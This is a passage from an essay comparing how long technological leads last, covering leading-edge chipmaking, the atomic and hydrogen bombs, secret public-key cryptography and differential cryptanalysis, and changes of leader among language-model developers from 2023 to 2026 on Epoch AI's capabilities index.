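Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if these trends continued, the market could support only one leading-edge manufacturer from some point between 2026 and 2032. They did not expect this to happen, and offered the calculation as proof that the trends had to change. In late 2026, three firms still make leading-edge chips. Demand for AI chips has made the market grow much faster than 5% a year, and foundry revenue rose 36% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Governments also don't want to depend on one supplier, and the United States took a 10% stake in Intel in August 2025.

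An industry with fewer chipmakers can still move quickly, but it has less protection against mistakes. Paolo Gargini, who led the international roadmap, told Communications of the ACM that two suppliers were sufficient and three were great. When Intel's transistor density stopped rising in 2014, TSMC was close enough to take the lead within three years. If TSMC had also stalled, record density might have stayed flat for much longer, since only Samsung could have raised it.

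This history supports Christiano's claim that leads stay small in fields with heavy spending, if they are measured in years of progress. Neither Intel's largest lead nor TSMC's current one comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But a small lead can last, because a follower can match each of the leader's advances a few years later and never catch up. Intel led in transistor design from 2007 until about 2015, although TSMC or Samsung eventually copied each step.

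### Which features AI developers share

AI developers also depend on the same chipmakers. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to Epoch AI, so a better process soon helps every developer that can buy the chips. Some benefit more than others because the chips are scarce. CNAS (2026), a research group in Washington, quotes TSMC's chief executive saying that the shortage of wafers was holding back AI more than the shortage of electricity. A developer that has already ordered many chips can therefore gain an advantage that a rival can't quickly buy.

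Rising costs could also reduce the number of AI developers, as they did with chipmakers. The cost of training the largest models has risen much faster than 13% a year, but so have the revenues of the companies that train them. Whether developers drop out depends on which grows faster. An AI developer can also have a setback like Intel's if a training run disappoints after months of work.

Customers can switch suppliers more easily in AI than in chipmaking. Redesigning a chip for another foundry's process may take a year or more, while a software company can often try a rival's language model in an afternoon. A leading AI developer is therefore likely to lose sales sooner after a mistake than a leading foundry. AI developers that fall behind can also catch up sooner, because they don't need to spend years building a fab and learning to run it.

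AI has no equivalent of the semiconductor industry's roadmap, which set out for every supplier and rival what the next node should achieve and when. Chips are also easier to inspect than AI models, because anyone can buy a chip, cut it open and measure the transistors. A chipmaker has to sell chips in large numbers to earn back the cost of its fab, so rivals find out about a new process soon after it goes into production, whereas an AI developer can keep its best model unpublished.

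Progress in chips also reinforced itself. Flamm points out that cheaper computers made it cheaper to simulate and design the next generation of chips. But chipmakers sold those computers to everyone, including their rivals, so the whole field benefited. An AI developer that uses its best model for research can keep that benefit to itself as long as it doesn't release the model.

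## Two secret projects: the atomic bomb and public-key cryptography

Governments have sometimes developed whole technologies in secret. The United States built the atomic bomb this way during the Second World War. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, secretly invented public-key cryptography, the kind of encryption that now protects payments on the internet. The bomb broke the record for explosive power in its first test. GCHQ's lead never showed in any public record, and most cryptographers first heard of it in 1997.

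### How far ahead of the trend the bomb was

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures an explosive's strength as the number of kilograms of TNT that would match one kilogram of it. Gunpowder, the oldest explosive in the data, dates from about 800 and had a strength of about 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before the atomic bomb, dates from 1942 and had a strength of about 1.8. Strength had therefore risen 3.6-fold in 1,142 years, doubling about every 620 years. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Going from 1.8 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven doublings, or about 7,000 years at the old rate.

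*Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) quoted the group's earlier figure of about 6,000 years. The exact number matters little, because a straight-line trend, or an exponential one that leaves out gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years. The calculation slightly understates the jump, since it uses the weight of the whole atomic bomb but only the weight of the explosive in ordinary bombs.

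The atomic bomb did not make explosive energy cheaper at first. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that an additional bomb like Fat Man cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Including development costs, the first nine bombs cost about $111,000 a ton. These figures are rough, because the price of a bomb comes from an anecdote about a remark made before take-off, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of an ordinary bomb. Costs then fell quickly. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a short online essay, estimates that, for the same number of deaths, atomic bombing cost about as much as firebombing during the war and about a tenth as much by 1950.

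AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for the difference that is close to Christiano's argument: progress should be smoother on whatever people care about most, and armies cared about cost. The bomb gives this idea some support, but armies also cared about how much destruction one aeroplane could cause, and that changed in a single day.

### Why nobody built a weaker bomb first

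When a neutron splits a uranium or plutonium nucleus of the right kind, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material without splitting a nucleus. A lump twice as wide has eight times the volume but four times the surface, so a smaller share escapes. Below a certain mass, called the *critical mass*, each split causes fewer than one more on average, and the reaction dies out. Above it, each split causes more than one, and the reaction grows until the lump blows itself apart.

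Half a critical mass therefore gives no explosion, whereas half the usual amount of TNT would give half an explosion. Christiano expects somebody to build a worse version first, but a worse version of the atomic bomb would have been useless.

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) separates this threshold from the jump in the strength of explosives. Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with a chain reaction concerns only the threshold. AI Impacts attributes the jump in strength to the difference between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. A bomb a hundred times less efficient than Fat Man would still have been 45 times as strong as TNT. The threshold ruled out small early versions, and the energy difference made the first working bomb so powerful.

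The bomb also had a high starting cost, because a country needed factories to make enriched uranium or plutonium before it could test anything. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* asks why anyone would spend a little each year if success clearly required a huge sum. Physicists mostly came to believe a bomb was possible from about 1939, and within a few years the United States was spending about $2 billion on it. Christiano said a similarly abrupt rise in spending would move him towards expecting a jump in AI. By 1940 physicists could also give the strong reasons he asks for, based on calculations about neutrons that the history of explosives would never have suggested.

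### What other governments knew

The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* says the American project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Most of the money went into making the nuclear material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* says the Oak Ridge site had cost $1.19 billion by the end of 1945, mainly for two plants that enriched uranium by different methods. In 1996 dollars, Brookings estimates that the first four bombs cost about $5 billion each, compared with $64 billion for all the tanks America built for the war.

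Most Americans were astounded when they learned of the atomic bomb project in August 1945, but the physics behind it was no secret. The historian David Holloway described its spread in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee working in Birmingham, published a paper on how to calculate a critical mass. He and Otto Frisch then worked out in a private memorandum that a bomb needed kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used Peierls's paper and independently arrived at 10 kilograms, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union before they could publish the result.

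Britain decided to build a bomb in late summer 1941, and by October the spy John Cairncross had passed its main technical report to Moscow. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap, and nobody acted on the report. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 after other information arrived. That year the physicist Georgy Flyorov also wrote to him that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, which Flyorov took as a sign of secret work. German physicists never clearly understood how little uranium a bomb needed, and Werner Heisenberg asked the armaments minister for only a very small sum.

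Holloway puts the German project at about 1,000 people, and the Soviet one at about the same or fewer in early 1945. Four governments had considered the bomb, but only the United States was spending on the necessary scale. Because there was so little competing investment, the bomb, like AlphaFold 2, is only weak evidence against Christiano.

### Four years to the Soviet test

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. By AI Impacts' measure, the Soviet Union was about 7,000 years behind in July 1945, but it caught up in just over four years. The measure uses the earlier rate of progress, which came from chemists looking for better chemical explosives and didn't show how fast a government could build an atomic bomb once it knew that one worked.

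After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his first priority, although the war had devastated the Soviet Union. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, about half of them looking for or mining uranium. In August 1945, Soviet officials didn't know where they would get enough uranium. Khariton's team found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which saved a year on the first Soviet reactor. In December 1945 General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but the Soviet Union soon found large deposits in its zone of Germany.

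Spies helped as well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, gave the Soviet Union key information on how to set off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core inwards, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The first Soviet bomb copied the American design. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (November 1950). If Dean was right, the American lead would have lasted five or six years without Fuchs. Holloway also thinks Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without intelligence, only more slowly.

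The hydrogen bomb is a better test of how quickly a rival catches up without a design to copy. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* summarises research in the Russian archives. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the workable American design in the spring of 1951. Fuchs had passed on earlier American ideas, but they were wrong and may have slowed the Soviet physicists, who tried to make one of them work until early 1954. They then found their own version of the Teller–Ulam design, about three years after the Americans.

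American officials had made widely different guesses about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. They learned of the first Soviet test because Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had pushed for a system to detect distant tests, and it was ready just in time. The Soviet government said nothing until President Truman announced the explosion three weeks later. Holloway thinks the test might have stayed secret without the detection system, and the United States would then have kept believing in a lead it no longer had. The news also stunned British scientists. A reviewer recalls in the London Review of Books article *Klaus Fuchs* that they had believed Stalin first heard of the bomb from Truman in 1945.

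The American monopoly also rested on fewer bombs than its fame suggests. By the end of its 1946 tests, the country had built nine and had four left. Other countries took much longer than the Soviet Union to build their own. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, one of the Oak Ridge plants, Britain first tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Britain took longer than the Soviet Union even though its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. How long a lead lasts depends a great deal on how much the nearest rival is willing to spend.

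### Encryption without a shared secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to send each other coded messages first had to share a secret key. Armed forces needed vast quantities of keys and struggled to manage them. Everyone assumed that sharing keys was unavoidable, reasoning that a recipient who knew no more than an eavesdropper could read no more than the eavesdropper could.

In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis explains how he came to doubt this while working at GCHQ. He read a wartime report from Bell Telephone in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, even though the two speakers share no secret. Ellis concluded that the two sides don't need a shared secret if the recipient takes part in the encryption. In January 1970 he proved that this was possible in principle, using three enormous tables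 that an enemy could also have. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table, and sends the result openly. The sender uses that result and the second table to scramble the message. The recipient unscrambles it with the third table and the original random number, which an enemy can't work out if the tables are large and irregular enough.

Nobody could build such tables. On 20 November 1973 Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, replaced them with arithmetic on prime numbers, and small numbers are enough to show the method:

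1. The recipient picks two primes, 3 and 5, and openly sends their product, 15.
2. The sender wants to send the number 2. She raises it to the power 15, which gives 32,768, divides by 15, and sends the remainder, 8.
3. The recipient finds a number that leaves remainder 1 when he multiplies it by 3 and divides by 4 (one less than 5). That number is 3.
4. He works out 8³ = 512, which leaves remainder 2 when he divides by 5. The same steps with the primes swapped give remainder 2 when he divides by 3. The only number below 15 that fits both is 2.

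Nobody knows a fast way to recover two primes of several hundred digits from their product, though a small product such as 15 is easy to factor. In January 1974 Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, proposed a scheme with a different mathematical basis. He later thought of a simpler one, in which each side sends one number to the other and both then calculate the same secret key.

Outside the agency, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, and in November they published a practical way to agree on a key. Their method was the same as Williamson's simpler scheme, except that they required one of the numbers to be prime. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described RSA in a memo of 4 April 1977. Ellis calls Cocks's method a special case of RSA.

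GCHQ was therefore more than six years ahead on the idea and almost three and a half years ahead on RSA. Its lead on the key agreement is harder to measure. By Ellis's account, Williamson had thought of it well before he wrote it up in August 1976, at about the time Diffie and Hellman were writing their own paper.

### What secrecy gained GCHQ

I can find no sign that Diffie and Hellman learned anything from GCHQ. Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history article from the US National Security Agency (NSA), calls their disclosure coincidental. In July 1976 Ellis read their first paper and judged that they had little idea how to make the scheme work. A month later they had solved the problem. On 15 October an NSA official recorded that public-key cryptography was no longer secret. His memo also supports GCHQ's claim to have been first, because it refers to Williamson's 1974 paper and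 was written long before GCHQ had a public reputation to defend. Diffie accepts that the two groups invented public-key cryptography in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

GCHQ published nothing, and no public product used the method, so outside cryptographers had almost no way to infer the lead. Diffie at least suspected it by September 1982, when he took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and asked how he had come to invent public-key cryptography. Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it. GCHQ published Ellis's history of the invention in December 1997, a few weeks after his death.

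Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ found the mathematics but missed its significance. Soldiers usually know in advance whom they will talk to, so they have less need than businesses to exchange secrets with strangers. Ellis's group also didn't think of digital signatures. Schneier says the first military device to use the method came only in the 1980s. He goes too far in saying that GCHQ did not see it as a solution to the problem of managing keys, since Ellis started from that problem. But he is right that the agency made little use of its lead of several years. The invention's main value came from millions of people using it, which secrecy prevented.

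### A code-breaking method that stayed secret for sixteen years

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds, using small look-up tables called S-boxes. IBM published the tables but not the reasons for choosing them, and many people suspected a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages.

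The real reason was a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. Write a ⊕ b for a string of bits that has a 1 wherever a and b differ. If a cipher mixes the same secret key k into two messages a and b, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

Mixing in the key doesn't change the difference between two messages, so an attacker who knows the difference still knows it afterward. An S-box then turns some differences into others more often than chance would. For one input difference in the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible pairs give the same output difference, while an even spread would give 2. An attacker can work out the key by following these likely differences through the rounds for a very large number of message pairs.

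Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, says that he and the rest of IBM's team knew the method by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. One of their rules was that no more than 8 of the 32 input pairs with a given difference could share an output difference. After talks with the NSA, they kept the rules secret, because publishing them would have revealed the method and weakened an American advantage over other countries.

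Outside researchers found differential cryptanalysis in stages. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 to break the Japanese cipher FEAL, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their later attack on full DES needed about 2⁴⁷ messages of their choosing, far too many to be practical.

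Unlike GCHQ's work, this lead left public evidence. DES was remarkably hard to attack in this way, and Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to its structure made it much weaker. But only someone who already knew the method could recognize that clue, and outsiders had earlier drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same tables. FEAL's designers had claimed that it was better than DES in several respects.

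### Which secrets the public could see

Each gap in the table runs from the first secret success to the first success by a rival or an outside researcher. Ideas are dated by their first written or published version.

| Secret | First in secret | Matched | Gap | Help from leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | Substantial |
| Hydrogen bomb design | Spring 1951 | Early 1954 | 3 years | Little or none |
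| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years | None known |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years | None known |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | None known |

Independent researchers matched four of the five secrets, so rivals did not need spies to catch up. The longest gap was for differential cryptanalysis, which rivals had the least reason to look for because no outsiders had heard of it. By contrast, everyone knew after 1945 that a bomb was possible, and a well-funded rival set to work on one as a result.

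Whether the public saw a lead depended on whether it could be used in secret, not on its size. The United States could not use its bomb without revealing it, but a code-breaker can read other people's messages for years without the public knowing. The work of Ellis, Cocks and Williamson changed no date in the public history of encryption up to 1997.

Past cases may also understate how long such leads can last. Ellis says that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only once keeping it clearly brings no further benefit, so the known cases are mostly secrets that had lost their value. Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir about IBM's work only after they had published their own. They then asked him whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, and he refused to say (Biham and Shamir, 1993, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*).

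## Who led in language models, 2023 to 2026

Language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Unlike GCHQ, the companies that build them earn most of their money by letting others use their work, so outsiders can test the models and compare the companies, at least on what they have released. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, covers more than three years of such releases.

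### Seventeen changes of leader

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no model scored higher on the index until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The lead had changed hands 17 times by the summer of 2026, including that change, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

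These figures treat each model separately, but a company often overtakes itself. In Epoch AI's table of scores, eight of the 17 changes of lead were one OpenAI model passing another, and the other nine moved the lead to a different company. OpenAI held the lead on about 80% of the days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that took the lead in June 2026. Three of OpenAI's leads lasted about six to seven months. Anthropic's two leads before Fable 5 lasted 40 and 84 days, and Google's two lasted 16 and 23 days.

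The record rose steadily throughout. Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and it rises 14 points a year. None of the models is more than 1.7 points above the line, which is about six weeks of progress. They are close to it partly because the line was fitted to them, but a model a year ahead of the rest would still stand out. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

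### How many months the leads were worth

At 14 points a year, one point equals a little under a month of progress. The table applies this rate to seven models that took the record. The rival in each row is the best model any other company had released by then, and the clock lead ends when another company releases a model with a higher score.

| Model | Released | Best rival | Gap in points | Capability gap | Clock lead |
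|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 7.5 | 6.4 months | 3.4 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2.4 | 2.1 months | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 3.1 | 2.6 months | 3.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Nov 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2.8 | 2.4 months | 0.8 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 2.0 | 1.7 months | 4.1 months |
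| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 5.8 | 5.0 months | 1.5 months |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 0.8 | 0.7 months | 2.8 months |

The two measures often disagree, mainly because companies release their largest models only every few months. OpenAI's o3 was about two months ahead, but no rival beat its score for seven months. Grok 4 came within 0.2 points after twelve weeks. GPT-5.5 Pro was five months ahead, but Anthropic passed it in less than seven weeks, probably because Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected partners.

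Many of the gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. For example, the 90% intervals for Claude Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9) overlap. Some of the 17 changes of leader may therefore be due to chance.

The gaps between companies are clearer further down the ranking. This table shows the best model each of ten developers had released by mid-August 2026.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Months behind the leader |
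|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17.1 |

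Google then closed much of the gap. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, about two and a half months behind.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* names these two as the top models on the index. Globaia's undated visual account of AI progress gives a record score of 174 and counts 12 changes of lead between companies since GPT-4. It gives GPT-4 a score of 122, about four points lower than before, so its figures probably come from the index after Epoch changed the fitting method in November. The 174 can't be compared directly with October's 169.

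The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives a slightly different order. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and took the lead from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models tie at 62, and OpenAI's models reach most scores at a much lower price.

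### What a release date can show

A company may have a model long before releasing it, so release dates can misidentify the leader. If company X finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while company Y finishes a slightly weaker one in April and releases it in May, Y appears to lead for two months although X was ahead the whole time. Release dates can also be ambiguous. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October.

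A company may also choose not to release its best kind of model. After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, the only Google models added to the index through early September were small, cheap ones, mostly from the Flash line. Argon then scored nine points higher than the Flash model released in early September, a gain that would normally take almost eight months. Some of that jump may be real progress, but some of it only reflects which models Google had been releasing.

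When a rival responds very quickly, it must already have had unreleased work under way. OpenAI retook the lead from Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 in 23 days, too little time to develop such a model from scratch. GPT-5.2 must have been well advanced when Google released its model, so Google's real lead was smaller than the 2.4 months in the table, if it had one at all.

### From o1 to DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI's o1 is the clearest case of one company finding a new method first. Earlier language models usually began answering at once, but OpenAI trained o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It did this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI released a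 preview and a smaller version, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and the full model that December.

Models without the new reasoning method had improved by about 6 points a year, which would have put the record at about 134 in mid-December 2024. The full o1, which used the method, scored 142.7, more than a year ahead of that trend. Progress then continued at more than twice the old rate because developers could keep improving the new kind of training. This is close to the prediction by Christiano's critic that a new idea usually speeds up progress without causing one enormous jump.

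OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users and said little about how it was trained. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, still showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139.7 on the index, making it the first model from another company to pass o1-mini, a little over four months after o1-mini's release. It was three points below the full o1, a gap equal to two and a half months of progress.

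DeepSeek also explained its method. In one experiment, its researchers gave V3, their ordinary language model, problems whose answers a computer could check. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for using a required layout, without showing it any examples of human reasoning. Its score on the same mathematics contest rose from about 16% to 71%. For R1, they first trained the model on some written examples to make its reasoning easier to read, and later trained it further on its own best answers.

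DeepSeek's firm trend jumped by 6.6 points in the 25 days between V3 and R1, equal to almost six months of normal progress, while the field trend did not move. DeepSeek corresponds to developer C in the five-developer example, and R1 is the kind of catch-up jump that Christiano expects. Google released a reasoning model one day after R1, and Anthropic followed in February. At the end of March, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1.

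Several things made it easy to catch up with OpenAI. It had shown that the method worked, and news reports had mentioned a secret OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning since November 2023. OpenAI also said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. DeepSeek later denied copying reasoning examples from those models to train R1. Given the 2023 reports, OpenAI had probably worked on the idea alone for longer than the four months between the releases of o1-mini and R1.

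### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours of processor time. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. The figure excludes staff, earlier experiments, and the cost of buying the chips. Many investors took the $5.6 million figure to mean that developers would need far fewer expensive chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day in January 2025. DeepSeek later said the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000.

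Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that month that V3 was an expected point on an existing trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's", so an equally good model should now cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models, by an amount equivalent to another twofold difference in cost, so he would expect it to cost about eight times less than they did. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with his figure for Sonnet.

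The factor of two is the weakest step. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, objected that Amodei's claim about the quality gap rested mostly on tests that Anthropic had not published. The ECI gives Wolf some support. V3 scored 133.1, between the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and the October 2024 version (134.3). But V3's 90% interval runs from 128.6 to 135.6, so it may have been somewhat worse than both.

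If DeepSeek's V3 was as good as Sonnet, the cost trend alone explains only a three- to fourfold saving. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was more than five times cheaper, which puts DeepSeek about four months ahead of the trend. That is a good result for one company, but a much smaller lead than the stock market seemed to fear.

Amodei explained R1 by arguing that reasoning training was still so new and cheap that any company with a strong ordinary model could do it. R1's low additional cost is consistent with this. He expected the situation to end as the leading companies spent much more on reasoning training.

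### How far behind open-weight models are

DeepSeek published the *weights* of R1, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could download and run it. The time by which such *open-weight* models lag behind the leading models shows how long a leading company keeps its advantage over people who can't or won't buy access to its models. Epoch estimates that this lag averaged about three months until late 2025 and about four months in 2026.

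Individual releases vary widely around those averages. In Epoch AI's table, R1 appeared 34 days after o1, the first closed model with a higher score. The lag was seven and a half months for DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, and a little over four months for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The longer lags since R1 fit Amodei's prediction that catching up would become harder, but they don't show the leading companies pulling steadily further ahead.

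The average also hides differences between skills. On Mantell and Stewart's figures for cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 in October 2026, compared with 171 for the best closed models. Its score was about level with those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics processor were a year or less behind the frontier.

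### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a model from a leading company, made a large gain on one test, ARC-AGI-3, while the general index hardly changed. The test consists of small interactive puzzle worlds without instructions. The player must work out by trial what the goal is and how the world works, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on 3 September.

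Both figures come from ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that passes the puzzles to a model and decides what it can remember between steps. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%, measured on a second harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. That harness may be closer to how people use the product, but older models did not have the same help, so only the standard-harness figures measure the gain over Opus 5.

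The index meanwhile rose by only two points, from 164 for the previous leader, Claude Fable 5.1, to 166 for Astra, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch's trend line for that date was at 165.3, so Astra was less than a month ahead of the trend. Different companies led in mathematics and software that month. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, three points below Fable 5.1.

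Part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the percentage scale, because the same improvement moves a score most near 50%. Converting scores to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), removes this effect. The best score in March 2026 was 0.5%, which converts to −5.3, while the July score converts to −0.8 and Astra's to +0.5. The best result rose by about 4.5 units in the four months to July and about 1.4 units in the next six weeks, or roughly one unit a month throughout. The test's score is not a simple share of correct answers, so this is only a rough conversion. The steady rate suggests that Astra continued an extremely fast trend on this one skill.

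Scores on ARC Prize's test rose from almost nothing to more than 50% in under six months, yet someone following only the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have seen nothing unusual. Because ARC Prize published the scores, rival developers knew which test to work on. If a developer took the lead in a skill that no test measures, there would be no published scores to show it.

### What GPT-4's year counts for

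The leads since 2024 fit the crowded-field argument well. Many rich companies have pursued the same goal, and the largest lead in the record was about six months of progress. Even OpenAI's o1, which came from a new method, stayed ahead of other companies' models for less than four months. Rivals caught up without a copy of o1 or a description of how OpenAI trained it.

GPT-4's lead was longer. When Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, it was 6.7 points behind GPT-4. That gap was more than a year of progress at the period's rate of 6 points a year, or ten months at Epoch's other estimate of 8 points a year. The exact date the lead ended is uncertain, because the scores of early models are particularly uncertain and Claude 3 Opus eventually passed GPT-4 by only 0.3 points.

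A defender of Christiano can say that the field was not yet crowded with developers spending heavily. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, by OpenAI's account, and few other groups had spent anything similar on one language model. Investment rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and leads then became shorter. But they became shorter partly because progress sped up. A seven-point lead equaled about fourteen months of progress at the old rate and equals six at the new one. Measured in points, o1 was slightly further ahead of its best rival than GPT-4 had been of Claude 2.

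By Epoch AI's scores, Google took fourteen months after GPT-4's release to produce a better model, and two years to take the top score for the first time. It took this long even though it had more money than OpenAI and had trained a very large language model by 2022. Its researchers had also invented the transformer, the network design GPT-4 uses, in 2017.

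## Claude Mythos Preview: ahead of its maker's trend, close to the industry's

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and building attacks on them. Selected organisations that maintain important software got access for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic reported that month that, on its own index, the model was about five months ahead of the trend line through the company's earlier models. An outside estimate based on every company's models put the lead at about one month.

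### A line in two pieces

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, roughly the point where it fits two years of progress into one. But a company can also progress faster by hiring more people or buying more chips. In its *System Card* (2026), the report it published with the model, Anthropic therefore looks for *AI-attributable acceleration*, the part of a speed-up that AI causes. It first checks whether progress has sped up at all.

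For this check, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index, keeping its statistical method, *item response theory*. Anthropic's version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with Epoch's.

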